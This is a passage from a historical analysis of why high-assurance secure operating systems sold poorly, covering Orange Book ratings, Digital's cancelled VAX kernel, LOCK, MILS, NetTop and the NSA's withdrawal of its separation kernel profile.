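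A planning office could run one copy of VMS for secret work and another for unclassified work on the same VAX. When the unclassified copy tried to read a disk, the processor would pass control to the kernel, which would check whether that virtual machine was allowed to use the disk. An attacker who took full control of the unclassified copy would still have to get past the kernel to reach the secret one, so both copies could stay outside the TCB. The processor had to pass control to the kernel whenever an operating system tried something sensitive, so the design extended down to the microcode, the built-in instructions that tell the processor how to carry out each operation.

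The VAX kernel resembles Rushby's separation kernel, but it contained almost 50,000 executable statements, which made it much bigger than the one at Malvern. The team never completed its formal top-level specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines. Lipner later conceded that the formal work and the programming were never as closely connected as he would have liked.

Full testing of Digital's kernel at outside sites began in late 1989. Its builders called the test highly successful and believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating. But they had designed it for a VAX that was now near the end of its life and looked slow and expensive next to newer models. To save time, they had also left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and potential users complained. The kernel was built for time-sharing, while many offices had moved to workstations.

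Digital canceled the project in 1990 and never sold the kernel. Some of the builders thought there were enough potential users, but Lipner, the responsible manager, decided that the market was too small and that canceling was better than shipping a product that would lose money. He said Digital had plans to fix the hardware, networking and workstation problems but could not convince itself that sales would ever cover the cost.

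The timing of that decision supports Lipner's argument. A company may refuse to start an A1 project because of the full cost, but by 1990 Digital had spent most of a decade on the kernel and had already paid much of that cost. It concluded that future sales would not cover even the remaining work.

However, potential customers were judging an old design without Ethernet. Some might have bought a version that arrived in 1985, or one with a network connection. So the cancellation is good evidence that Digital expected few sales of this product, but weaker evidence that nobody wanted its security. The kernel's engineering kept its reputation. More than two decades after the test, *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) drew on it for lessons about access control, layering, keeping the design small, and verification.

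### IBM and Honeywell made similar choices

IBM gave up on a product at a similar stage. In the mid-1980s it built a version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, to meet class B2. Lipner reports that IBM stopped marketing it and gave it to Trusted Information Systems, the security consulting company Walker had founded. The company later completed two B2 evaluations of Secure Xenix.

IBM had already paid to develop the product, so the cost of development doesn't easily explain that gift. IBM must have expected too little revenue from the product to justify further attention. A small consulting company evidently thought otherwise, so there probably was a market, but one too small to interest IBM.

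Honeywell came closest to measuring the demand for proof by itself. When it decided to rework SCOMP for more modern hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would open up at most 5% more of the market than a B3 rating.

On LOCK, the formal work for A1 had raised the labor on the whole program by about 22%. The comparison is rough because the two projects were different, but few vendors would raise their costs by about 20% to reach 5% more customers. Honeywell stopped the formal work and aimed for B3.

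Honeywell's estimate doesn't settle why the extra market was so small. Bonneau recalled that government requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements that agencies would then waive or weaken. Honeywell's marketing staff may have learned not to believe the requests. In that case, the 5% reflected how seriously the government took its own requirements, which was Schell's complaint.

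### The evaluations and "C2 by '92"

Lipner gives yearly counts of Orange Book evaluations. Combined with his description of what vendors had completed by 1990, they divide as follows.

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 56 | 76 |

The table counts evaluations rather than products, and some vendors had several versions of one product evaluated. Even so, only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, where the Center had expected the important work to happen. Another 28 were at B1. More than half of all evaluations therefore covered systems with mandatory access control, but most of those were at B1, the introductory level.

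The Center responded to the shortage of evaluated products with the slogan "C2 by '92". A national committee on information systems security issued the policy behind the slogan in 1987. It required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. The Center hoped the requirement would create demand and vendors would then fill its list of evaluated products.

The policy seems to have worked at C2. Vendors completed two to four evaluations of all classes a year until 1991, then 17 in 1994, two years after the target date. Most vendors submitted the standard operating systems they were already selling. Government customers soon found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not gone through a C2 evaluation, so agencies often complied without trying.

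The C2 rule did not help vendors of systems rated B2 or above. An agency could comply with a C2 system, so the rule gave its purchasing office no reason to pay more for B2 or A1. Later evaluations in the high classes included those of new SCOMP versions and the two of Secure Xenix, but Lipner finds no new projects aimed at B2 or above after the change.

But sales at B2 and above had already disappointed the Center before "C2 by '92," so the policy did not kill the demand for high assurance. Those sales are probably one reason the Center turned to C2. Lipner thinks its leaders had also come to accept that mandatory controls had serious limits. The policy probably made the weak demand permanent by making C2 officially sufficient for agencies.

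Buyers also treated the C2 rating loosely. In 1996 Microsoft's Windows NT was spreading through the defense sector, although its C2 rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive. An office that connected the machine to its network was running an unrated configuration.

Schell had wanted the Center to favor the highest classes. He proposed that the government pay for evaluations at A1, perhaps share the cost at B3, and charge vendors for anything lower. Officials could not find a workable way for a government agency to charge vendors, so the government paid for its evaluators' work at every class. Vendors who wanted C2 ratings for ordinary products therefore got the same subsidy as vendors who attempted the much harder high classes.

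The government was also slow to help its own buyers. The NCSC, as the Center was later called, offered contract language for buying evaluated products in *A Guide to Procurement of Trusted Systems*. The guide is dated 30 June 1993, nearly ten years after the Orange Book and three years after Digital had given up. Some agencies wrote their own requirements before then, but a purchasing officer who knew little about security would have needed this help much earlier.

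### Export controls shrank the market further

Vendors might have made up for weak demand at home by selling to allied governments. But in 1991 the builders of the VAX kernel wrote that the State Department's "extremely onerous" export rules for operating systems at B3 and A1 would probably have interfered with many sales, even to close NATO allies. Export restrictions were partly why Digital expected too small a market.

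The rules gave vendors a reason not to improve their products, because a company whose product reached B3 could lose some of its foreign customers. The government had a reason for the rules, since secure computers make a foreign state harder to spy on, and spying on foreign states was one of the NSA's main jobs. But the NSA was also trying to persuade vendors to build the most secure products they could.

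The tools that vendors needed for A1 had the same problem. Walker had objected to the forced move to Multics and to the export controls on approved proof tools. In private he went further, telling NSA managers to keep their people away from promising technologies "because they'll kill them". He was describing a loss of supply, but slow progress in the tools also reduced demand by keeping A1 products late and expensive.

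Nobody has a good figure for the lost foreign sales. They may have mattered a lot to Digital, which sold computers around the world. But they don't explain why American agencies bought so few American systems, since export rules didn't apply to those purchases.

### Buyers cannot see assurance

Even a customer who wants a secure product may refuse to pay for one if it looks the same as an insecure product. *Computers at Risk*, a 1991 report from the National Academies Press, compares assurance to the wood in a painted picnic table. A table built from pressure-treated lumber may last longer than another with the same size, number of seats and paint, but a buyer can't tell them apart by looking.

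The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 what this does to a market, using the example of used cars, where the bad ones are called "lemons". Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, later applied the argument to computer security.

Suppose half the operating systems on sale are secure and half are not:

- A secure system is worth $1,000 to a buyer and costs the vendor $800 per copy.
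- An insecure system is worth $400 to a buyer and costs the vendor $300 per copy.

A buyer who can't tell a secure system worth $1,000 from an insecure one worth $400 will pay at most the average, $700. At that price the vendor of the secure system loses $100 on every copy and leaves the market. Buyers then realize that only insecure systems remain and will pay no more than $400. The secure system disappears even though buyers would have paid more than it cost if they could have recognized it.

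*Musings on a Book of Orange* argues that "people don't pay for invisible assurance." On this view, sales may have been low even though customers cared about security, because they could not see the assurance they would be paying for.

The Orange Book ratings were an attempt to solve this problem by giving buyers an expert's assessment of a product. But they were of limited use to companies because the Center rated products against military requirements. The later Common Criteria levels were hard to interpret without reading the profile behind them. According to Lipner, independent researchers began publishing security holes in commercial products in the late 1990s, and evaluated products fared no better than the rest. This is weak evidence about A1 products, since most of the evaluated products had much lower ratings, but it gave buyers a good reason to distrust certificates in general.

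The lemons argument explains the government's purchases less well. The Department of Defense wrote the criteria, ran the evaluations and employed the people who knew exactly what an A1 rating meant. If its agencies still bought C2 systems, they did so knowing which product had more assurance. An individual purchasing office might not have known, but the government as a whole could have told it what to buy.

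Green Hills Software offered INTEGRITY to commercial enterprises in 2008, the same year INTEGRITY-178B received its certificate. The offer looks like a good test of the lemons argument, because the evaluation result was public and companies no longer had to guess about the kernel's quality or wait for an evaluation. Yet INTEGRITY did not become common on office computers or in corporate data centers.

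That counts somewhat against the idea that companies were only waiting for a trustworthy certificate. But this certificate applied to a single circuit board, not to the PCs and servers that companies used. Green Hills is also privately held, so outsiders can't check how many companies bought the system or why others turned it down.

### What happened when the government insisted

Lipner and Schell both expect few sales, so the sales figures don't show which of them is right. They disagree about what would have happened if the government had written high-assurance requirements into its contracts and kept them there.

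In the 1970s the Strategic Air Command wanted to send new target coordinates to its Minuteman missiles electronically. Schell warned its commander that an enemy who had tampered with the software could alter the coordinates in transit. The commander took the warning seriously, and the request for proposals for the network, SACDIN, required a security kernel. An early draft of the Orange Book listed SACDIN's communications processors among the systems likely to meet A1. Blacker, another military network project, did reach A1.

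So contractors would build high-assurance systems for a customer who insisted, which supports Schell. But the government paid for SACDIN and Blacker as individual military programs, so neither shows that Digital or IBM could have made money selling a general-purpose A1 system to many agencies. The "C2 by '92" rule changed what commercial vendors submitted for evaluation, but C2 required only modest changes to products they already sold. Lipner concludes that the government was never a big enough customer to change how vendors built their products, and the history of C2 is consistent with his conclusion.

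The government was also willing to spend money on the problem. *Multilevel Security*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, puts the Defense Department's spending on multilevel security research at several billion dollars between about 1980 and 2005. By comparison, SCOMP's sales were very small, at fewer than 30. The Department could have afforded to buy far more high-assurance systems than it did, so its agencies must have preferred something else.

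Smith says that after LOCK the NSA turned to SELinux and "flushed formal assurance down the toilet". SELinux adds mandatory access control to Linux, an ordinary operating system with a huge amount of code that nobody has proved secure. The NSA evidently still wanted mandatory controls, which is some evidence against Lipner's claim that customers didn't value them. But it stopped paying for the assurance, which Schell thought the government needed most.

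Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) says that high development costs and a small user community together kept multilevel security out of commercial products. That is a fair description of the commercial side, where Lipner's argument is stronger because most companies had no use for labels and the few exceptions could not support an A1 product. Schell is right that government agencies asked for high assurance and then bought something else, but it is less clear whether they did so out of indifference.

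The waivers that Bonneau described would be the best evidence if someone could establish who asked for them and why. If an agency waived a requirement because it didn't care about the threat, that would support Lipner's argument. But an agency might have cared a great deal and waived it because the secure system could not run the programs its staff needed.

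## The case that too little software ran on these systems

A security kernel needs applications, device drivers and administration tools to be useful. Agencies that waived their security requirements may have done so because the secure products came with so little of this software. Smith describes the A1 systems as generally costly, special-purpose machines that did not support the programming interfaces of familiar operating systems. Customers therefore couldn't simply install the programs they already used.

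A vendor could write the missing software, but much of it had to handle data of several classifications at once. Such a program usually needs an exemption from the kernel's rules, and every exempt program joins the TCB. The vendor had to choose between a small product that did very little and a useful one too large to analyze. This would have held down sales even among buyers who wanted high assurance and could afford it.

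### How a print queue joins the trusted computing base

Rushby's print spooler had trouble deleting files after printing them, but the kernel's rules would interfere even earlier, when the spooler adds a job to a queue. Suppose an office has one printer for each classification, each with its own queue, and a single spooler that accepts everyone's jobs. The spooler has to read top-secret documents, so it runs as a top-secret program. If someone prints an unclassified lunch menu, the kernel's "no write down" rule stops the spooler from adding it to the unclassified queue. The kernel compares only labels, so it can't distinguish the menu from a page of a top-secret document.

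MacKenzie and Pottinger point out that the office could avoid the exemption by running a separate spooler for each classification. With four classifications, it would need four spoolers, and it would have to do the same for backups and network connections. This would bring back much of the duplication that a multilevel computer was supposed to remove.

Designers usually exempted the print spooler from the kernel's access rules, and then had to show that it never mixed data of different classifications, even when a hostile user sent it a job designed to make it do so. For example, they had to check that it cleared its memory between jobs and never put a document in the wrong queue. A proof about the kernel couldn't show this, because the kernel didn't enforce those rules on the spooler. In SCOMP, the trusted software outside the kernel was about as large as the kernel itself.

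LOCK's designers narrowed such exemptions with a mechanism called type enforcement. It assigns each program to a domain and each piece of data to a type, and a table lists what each domain may do with each type. Not even a privileged user can turn type enforcement off. Suppose a labeling program stamps a document's classification on every page. If only that program can create data of the type "ready to print", and the printer driver can read nothing else, every document must pass through the labeling program before it reaches the printer. This limits the damage a faulty program can do, but someone still has to verify the labeling program.

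### Strict rules and military email

Designers could also keep the TCB small by refusing exemptions and making users work within the rules. ADEPT-50, an early system that the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War, gives some idea of the effect on users. It classified each new file at the highest level of any file its author had opened during the session, and let only people with access to all of those earlier files open the new one.

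If an officer read a top-secret report in the morning and wrote a harmless memo in the afternoon, the memo would therefore be top secret. If the officer shared the report only with Adams, and another file that was open only with Baker, neither Adams nor Baker could read the memo. Schaefer, who worked on ADEPT-50, recalls that users found this confusing and frustrating because their new files quickly became inaccessible to everyone else.

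The armed forces later ran a much longer trial with email. From May 1977 to September 1979, operations staff at the US Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii handled their messages with a program called SIGMA. *Military Message Experiment* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) explains that SIGMA ran on an ordinary, insecure operating system, but its interface behaved as if there were a security kernel underneath. The Navy and its partners could therefore find out how the kernel's rules affected people's work without building it first.

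One early design allowed no exemptions. An officer who received a secret message couldn't use the automatic reply feature to send an unclassified answer, because the feature copies the addressees, subject and references from the original, and this would put information from a secret message into an unclassified one. Users made clear in early discussions that they would not accept this. The designers then added a trusted process that could move information downward, but only after the user pressed a confirmation key.

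Lipner's account that the controls proved almost unusable in a Navy email experiment fits the strict design that users rejected, but not the version they worked with. Wilson and colleagues judged the restrictions in that version tolerable. Most users did not find them too restrictive, and only a few objected to rereading a text before lowering its classification.

However, few users understood the security rules, and many thought the confirmation keys were an unnecessary bother. Someone who presses a key out of habit will probably press it when a Trojan horse prompts for it. The staff worked in an area where everyone needed a top-secret clearance, and Wilson and colleagues thought this made the staff less conscious of security than people who work alongside uncleared coworkers.

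The relaxed design also brought back the spooler problem. Message programs like SIGMA contained around half a million instructions, which Wilson and colleagues considered impossible to verify. A real version would have needed a much smaller trusted process, written separately and examined closely. The trial showed that staff could work under relaxed multilevel rules, but because SIGMA had no real kernel, the trial did not show that anyone could have built a secure system to enforce them.

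Designers of message systems took the need for exceptions seriously. *Implementing message systems in multilevel secure environments* (1982) compares 16 approaches and treats planned departures from the Bell-LaPadula rules, made for users' convenience, as a major influence on the design. At the Naval Research Laboratory, Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean went further and defined security for the message system rather than the operating system under it. They published their model in 1984, with an informal version that users could understand. Nobody built a trustworthy implementation, so it remains unclear whether their approach would have made the proofs easier.

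### LOCK ran Unix at nearly full speed

Programs that handle only one classification at a time are easier to support. LOCK's TCB stored data as a flat collection of objects with system-assigned numbers. LOCK/ix, the Unix layer on top, presented these objects as the named files and directories that Unix programs expect. Each user ran a separate copy of LOCK/ix for each classification they were working at. The TCB's rules applied even to commands from the Unix superuser, who can normally do anything on a machine. A Trojan horse that took over a user's copy for secret work could therefore reach only what the TCB allowed at that level.

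This arrangement slowed LOCK only slightly. It achieved 97% of the performance of a comparable Unix system, well above the government's target of at least 80%. The comparison favored LOCK, which had a second computer for its security decisions while the Unix machine had a single processor. But a customer would hardly have noticed a 3% difference, so poor performance can't explain why LOCK failed to sell.

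LOCK's lack of graphics and networking did more harm. Its designers followed the Orange Book, which did not cover networks, and assumed they could add networking later. Secure Computing eventually paid for the networking work out of its own research budget.

Both additions were harder on a multilevel system than on an ordinary one. When a secret window is next to an unclassified one, the software that draws them handles data from both. It decides which window receives the user's typing, and if it supports copy and paste, it can move text between them. It therefore needs the same scrutiny as the print spooler. The networking software has a similar problem if one connection carries traffic of several classifications.

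Digital's VAX kernel ran its customers' existing programs but never reached the market. Compatibility with older software was evidently not enough once customers had started to expect networking and graphical windows.

### The parts of a MILS system

MILS kept ordinary software out of the TCB by leaving the sensitive work to a few small components, but somebody had to write and sell those components.

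A workstation that lets a planner use both networks needs considerably more software than the supply-order device described earlier, which needs only a kernel, a guard and two sets of networking software.

| Part | What it does | When the separation depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Checks data that crosses between partitions | Always |
| Network stack | Sends and receives data over a network | When partitions of different classifications share it |
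| File system | Organizes data on a disk | When partitions of different classifications share it |
| Display manager | Shows several partitions on one screen and directs the user's typing | Always |
| Configuration tool | Turns the permitted flows into tables for the kernel | Unless someone checks the tables it produces |

A file system used only by the secret partition can be large and unreliable, because a fault in it exposes nothing to the unclassified side. If the secret and unclassified partitions share one disk and file system, the file system has to keep their files separate every time. The developer can either verify the file system or buy a second disk.

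The configuration tool is easy to overlook. Even a kernel with a perfect proof will permit a direct flow between the secret and unclassified networks if a faulty tool puts that flow in the kernel's tables. More partitions also make the tables harder to check by eye, since 3 partitions have 6 possible one-way flows between them and 20 have 380.

Under the MILS plan, different companies would supply kernels, guards, file systems, network stacks and display managers, and customers would combine them. Kernels existed, including INTEGRITY-178B, which NIAP certified under the SKPP. Guards existed too, though the Standard Mail Guard ran on a system derived from LOCK rather than on a separation kernel. There seems to have been no comparable supply of certified, reusable versions of the other parts. If so, each project had to write its own or do without, and lost much of the saving that MILS had promised.

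Costs were high even for developers who wanted to write their own applications. In *Separation Kernel*, an account of a project funded by a federal small-business research program, Galois called the price per unit and the cost of developing applications for separation kernels "prohibitive". It proposed a Linux-based environment in which developers could build and demonstrate an application before choosing a kernel. This suggests that developers had been committing to an expensive platform before they had anything to show a customer.

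Galois specializes in mathematical proof of software and had a commercial reason to describe the problem as serious, since the government was funding it to find a solution. It also gave no figures. But the complaint is plausible. A developer who pays for a kernel, its tools and a supported circuit board needs many sales to recover the money, so few applications would appear. Customers would then have less reason to buy the kernel, and its price would stay high.

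### NetTop put Windows first

A group of NSA researchers decided to start with the software people wanted and add as much security as they could. In the summer of 1999 the agency's senior advisory board warned that commercial products were taking over the government's most sensitive systems, and it asked for a way, within a year, to use these products more safely. The resulting system was NetTop. *NetTop Eight Years Later* (2008), by the system's co-inventors Meushaw and Simard, describes its history.

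NetTop let one PC replace several by running VMware, a commercial product that runs complete operating systems inside virtual machines, on top of SELinux. An analyst could have one copy of Windows connected to a top-secret network and another to a secret one, each in its own window. The researchers could also put security software in its own virtual machine. In their first prototype, which connected a laptop to a secure network, the encryption software ran outside Windows, so an attacker who took over Windows could reach it only through a network connection.

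The researchers agreed that MILS isolated partitions with very high assurance, but considered it less useful for typical users because it could not host Windows. Intel's processors at the time made hosting Windows hard. Digital's VAX kernel had relied on the processor to give it control whenever a guest operating system ran a sensitive instruction, but some sensitive Intel instructions behaved differently without handing over control. VMware dealt with this by rewriting parts of the guest's code while it ran, which took a lot of complex software.

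Before NetTop, others had tried to combine Microsoft's applications with high-assurance systems, and the NSA had built a high-assurance terminal that could reach several networks. Meushaw and Simard say that none of these was fast or convenient enough. NetTop ran Windows programs at a speed that users accepted.

The tradeoff was weaker assurance, because NetTop's TCB included VMware and the Linux kernel, which were much too large for the kind of analysis Anderson had asked for. The NSA had people attack the system instead of proving it secure. Seven analysts spent ten weeks trying to break out of a virtual machine. They could crash the one they controlled, but the host system and the other virtual machines kept running. In 2001, fifteen trainee network security specialists spent twelve weeks attacking a version with two networks. The host was so tightly restricted that the trainees asked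 the researchers to loosen its rules to give them a starting point. They suggested improvements but found nothing that would have stopped the project.

As Anderson's panel had pointed out in 1972, a failed attack doesn't show that a system has no holes. The NSA made up for some of the missing evidence by limiting how people could use NetTop. VMware was the only application on the host, and no network could reach the host directly. Every user was supposed to have clearance for the most sensitive network connected to the machine. The trainees thought NetTop was good enough to separate top-secret from secret data, but had reservations about recommending it for a machine that was also connected to an unclassified network.

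### Who bought NetTop, and who resisted it

On 10 September 2001, NSA managers met to decide NetTop's future and could not agree. After the attacks the next day, US Central Command in Florida, which led the military response, became a customer. It had to connect to many coalition networks and was running out of space and power for the equipment. The researchers built it a version that could reach six networks, with a Windows-style interface and support for two monitors.

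Users liked the system, but the people who had to maintain it were less enthusiastic. The NSA had not arranged round-the-clock support. When one copy of Windows crashed, an experienced operator pressed the computer's reset button, as is usual on a normal PC, and restarted all the virtual machines.

The part of the NSA that produced security equipment was harder to persuade because it considered NetTop's assurance too low. Its director approved NetTop for classified work more than three and a half years into the project, but only to separate top-secret from secret networks. Intelligence agencies then had to accredit it under another set of rules, which were not written for machines running several operating systems. The researchers had to explain the idea again to a new group of officials.

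The NSA licensed NetTop to Hewlett-Packard in November 2002 and to Trusted Computer Solutions about two years later. By 2008, the intelligence agencies had several thousand NetTop systems in daily use. The NSA itself bought few, because it had outsourced its computer support and NetTop did not fit the contractor's terms.

The agency continued in the same direction with its High Assurance Platform project, the next generation of NetTop. NetTop had also led to research on attestation, in which a computer measures its own software and reports the result to a central authority. Attestation can reveal that someone has altered the approved software, but it can't show that the approved software was secure. That requires a proof or a deep evaluation.

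NetTop had more than a hundred times as many copies in use as Honeywell had sold of the original SCOMP. The comparison is loose, because PCs were cheaper by then and the war had created urgent demand. But NetTop offered familiar software with less assurance, and the intelligence agencies adopted far more copies of it than of any A1 system. This is good evidence that the lack of software had kept government users away from high-assurance products. It also suggests that many of those users cared about separating their networks, contrary to the view that agencies were indifferent.

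Critics feared that NetTop would further shrink the market for high-assurance products. Meushaw and Simard replied that users had already chosen Windows, so the realistic alternative to NetTop was a less secure commercial product. They were defending their own invention, but the sales of earlier systems support their argument. They also approached several vendors of high-assurance operating systems about moving NetTop onto those systems, which would have given it a stronger base. The talks failed because the vendors were concerned about the effect on their existing products.

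Outside government, NetTop did no better than the A1 systems. Its inventors had expected a large commercial market to bring prices down, but that market never appeared. They could not tell whether companies didn't want the product or had hardly heard of it. Both licensees sold mainly to defense and intelligence customers and earned much of their money from services, so they had little reason to cut the price. Companies were buying VMware's virtual machine software in large numbers at the time, but few seem to have wanted the extra separation NetTop added. A lack of software therefore can't be the main reason high-assurance products failed with commercial customers.

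### Windows on a separation kernel

In 2005 and 2006, Intel and AMD added processor features that reliably hand control to the underlying software when a guest operating system attempts a sensitive operation. These features let a separation kernel run an unmodified copy of Windows in a partition. By the end of the decade, Green Hills and its competitor LynuxWorks both offered this.

This solved most of the problem for programs that work at a single classification. Customers could keep their applications, and Windows stayed outside the TCB, as Unix had on LOCK. The arrangement resembled NetTop but used a much smaller kernel in place of Linux.

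Shared devices remained difficult. If each partition has its own network card, and the hardware limits which memory the card can reach, a faulty driver harms only its own partition. But a laptop has one screen, one keyboard and usually one disk. Some program has to divide each of them between the secret and unclassified copies of Windows, and that program handles data from both. Windows can't do this, since it runs inside the partitions that need separating. So the vendor has to supply a trusted display manager and a trusted way to share the disk, and a customer who wants to move files between the partitions also needs a guard.

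The vendor also has to supply drivers. NetTop could use Linux's drivers, which already supported a great many PCs. A company selling its own kernel had to write or adapt drivers for every device it shared between partitions, including graphics chips whose makers often kept the details secret. Its product worked on a short list of PC models, which manufacturers replaced every year or two.

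## Why the NSA withdrew its separation kernel profile

The SKPP tied each certificate to particular hardware, so the short life of PC models was a problem for the NSA as well as for vendors. The agency withdrew the profile in 2011, when only one vendor had a kernel certified against it. Because the NSA had commissioned the standard, wanted the products and did some of the evaluation itself, its reasons for withdrawing the profile are better evidence about the cost of assurance than vendors' complaints.

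### Four years of drafting

Work on the SKPP began in 2003, when the NSA called a series of planning meetings. The agency then assigned four people from the MITRE Corporation and the Naval Postgraduate School to write the profile, and they started from an industry group's unpublished outline. In *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010), the four recalled that the SKPP was the first profile the US government had sanctioned for a "high robustness" product, meaning one that should resist the most capable attackers.

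One of the hardest parts was the rule a kernel applies before it lets data flow. The kernel has two tables. P2P lists the flows allowed between partitions, and S2R lists which programs may use which resources, such as a block of memory. In the original draft, which stood for two years, a flow needed permission from both tables:

ALLOWED(s, r, m) = [s, r, m] ∈ S2R and [s.p, r.p, m] ∈ P2P

Here s is the program, r is the resource, m is the mode (read or write), and s.p and r.p are the partitions that contain s and r.

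In August 2006 the team changed the rule so that a vendor could enforce only one of the two policies. In September the NSA told the team to let the detailed table override the partition table. The team submitted a compromise in October.

Suppose the partition table forbids all flows from the secret partition to the unclassified one, but the detailed table lets one secret program write to one unclassified block of memory. The original rule blocks the write and the September rule allows it. The final rule blocks it if the partition policy is active and allows it if only the detailed policy is active.

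Levin and colleagues describe the final rule as more complicated and less restrictive than the original, and found passages in the published profile that still assumed the original rule. They suggested that vendors make the original rule the default. Two customers with the same certified kernel could therefore have quite different protection, depending on their settings.

The rewriting also overlapped with the first evaluation, which Green Hills Software (2005) announced more than two years before the NSA published the final profile on 29 June 2007. The unfinished standard may account for some of that evaluation's three years and five months, so a later vendor might have needed less time.

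### One certified kernel and its rivals

Green Hills advertised both of INTEGRITY-178B's certificates as "EAL6+", which wasn't quite right. According to Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008), the laboratory found that the kernel met the high-robustness requirements but did not satisfy any standard EAL. Levin and colleagues confirm that the SKPP made no EAL claim, because there was no standard way to compare its many special requirements with EAL6. They call the profile's one mention of EAL6+ an editorial oversight.

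The most serious rival was VxWorks MILS 2.0 from Wind River, a large maker of embedded operating systems. It had entered formal evaluation by October 2009, when Wind River's Marc Brown discussed it in *'EAL 6+' says it all* (Military Embedded Systems, 2009). He said the company had written the kernel from scratch to meet the SKPP, in a few thousand lines of code, and was working with the NSA and the University of Idaho on the formal methods. Customers who changed hardware would need to re-evaluate only the lowest layers of software. Brown expected certification by the end of 2011.

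NIAP archived the SKPP on 1 September 2011, according to sec-certs' *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*, four months before Brown's deadline. VxWorks MILS evidently never received an SKPP certificate, since Green Hills still described its own kernel in 2020 as the only one that had. It isn't clear whether Wind River gave up before the withdrawal or because of it.

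LynuxWorks made the boldest claim, but it does not appear to have entered its LynxSecure kernel for evaluation. Electronic Design's *Lynuxworks LynxSecure 5.0 separation kernel and hypervisor* described the kernel as "designed for" EAL7. A data sheet, Unmanned Systems Technology's *LynxSecure Separation Kernel Hypervisor* (2014), still called it "certifiable" to that level three years after the SKPP was gone. Any vendor can say this without paying for an evaluation. When Green Hills Software (2011) announced its second certificate, it mocked competitors who offered promises and "certifiable" products.

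Timing explains much of this record, so it doesn't prove that vendors saw no market. A vendor that started on the day the NSA published the profile and took as long as Green Hills did the first time would have finished in late November 2010, only nine months before NIAP archived the profile. At that pace, a vendor that waited for the final text had to start within about nine months of publication to finish before the profile was archived.

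### Proofs about kernels on ordinary PCs

The NSA said in a short public notice that its work on SKPP evaluations had revealed difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when applied to complex commodity platforms". A commodity platform is a mass-market computer such as an office PC. The agency based its decision on research by its vulnerability analysts and cited three documents: an email to vendors, a set of questions and answers, and a March 2010 paper called "Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations". It did not explain the four difficulties in the notice.

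Complexity is the most fundamental. A proof about a separation kernel always depends on the hardware. It shows that data can't leak between partitions if the processor, memory and devices behave as the proof assumes. INTEGRITY-178B's certificate covered a single board, so the evaluators had a fairly short list of things to examine. A workstation contains several smaller computers that the kernel doesn't control:

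- Firmware starts before the kernel does. On a PC, part of it stays active afterwards, in a processor mode with more privilege than the kernel has.
- The controllers for the disk, network and graphics run their own software, and many can read and write memory without going through the main processor.
- Many business PCs have a management processor, which lets administrators repair a machine remotely even when its operating system has stopped.

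An attacker on the unclassified network who finds a flaw in the network card's software could take over the card. Because the card bypasses the kernel's memory tables, the attacker could then make it copy memory from the secret partition and send the contents out. The kernel would still be working as designed and the proof about it would still be correct, but the proof relies on an assumption about the card that would be false.

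Hardware limits on each device's memory access would stop this attack, but the proof would then also have to cover that hardware and the firmware that helps set it up. A flaw in the firmware may let the attacker switch the limits off.

Kernel developers and evaluators were still raising these problems in a 2018 survey by Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues, described in *Report on PP interoperability*. One respondent pointed out that on many processors a separation kernel has to trust software that is more privileged than the kernel and that it normally can't inspect. Other concerns in the survey were devices with direct access to memory, and caches that several processor cores share. A program can time its own use of a shared cache to learn what a program in another partition is doing, and two cooperating programs can use the cache as a covert channel.

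The SKPP tolerated some covert channels, but only under an assumption that suited embedded systems better than PCs. NIAP's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), the report on the profile's evaluation, states that if a kernel has such channels, the programs running on it must be trustworthy enough to outweigh the risk that they will use them. That may be reasonable for a small, carefully examined program in a radio, but workstation users wanted to run Windows, and nobody had comparable evidence that Windows was trustworthy.

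In *Separation Virtual Machine Monitors*, McDermott, Montrose and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory agreed with the NSA that separation kernels were stronger than any alternative, but that building them on modern commodity hardware was no longer justifiable. They blamed the steady growth of hardware features and built a prototype of a less ambitious design instead.

### Keeping a certificate valid

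The SKPP required a plan for maintaining each product's rating, and a rating is harder to maintain on a platform that changes often. Suppose a PC maker fixes security holes in its firmware every three months, and evaluators need six months to check a new version. By the time they approve one, the maker has released two more. The customer can run the certified firmware, with holes that attackers now know about, or the current firmware without a certificate.

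Wind River's plan to re-evaluate only the lowest layers would have helped, since most of the evidence about a kernel doesn't depend on the machine. But the firmware and device controllers change the most, and evaluators know the least about them.

The NSA may have meant the number of separate evaluations when it cited scalability. If three vendors had each sought certificates for ten PC models, and those models had been replaced every two years, evaluators would have faced 15 new combinations of kernel and PC model a year. In the four years of the SKPP, they completed two full certifications and one maintenance update. Because the NSA did the penetration testing itself, it could not clear a backlog by licensing more commercial laboratories.

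The cost would have risen with each of those combinations. Evaluators would also have needed the internal designs of firmware and chips, which manufacturers usually keep secret. A company that sells millions of PCs has little reason to share its designs to win an order for a few thousand.

This supports the argument that assurance cost too much, but it points more to the cost of upkeep than LOCK's records do. LOCK's 58% covered producing the evidence once. On a PC, the vendor and the NSA would have had to keep paying for as long as the product was on sale, and much of the money would have gone to examining hardware that neither had designed.

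However, the NSA complained about commodity platforms and did not claim in its notice that the SKPP had failed on embedded boards. NIAP's validators had called the profile "a very good set of requirements" for certain rigorously defined applications and wrote that it was not intended for general-purpose operating systems. The NSA could have restricted the SKPP to embedded systems, where it had worked at least twice, but the agency had a second reason for withdrawing the profile altogether.

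### Judging the whole system

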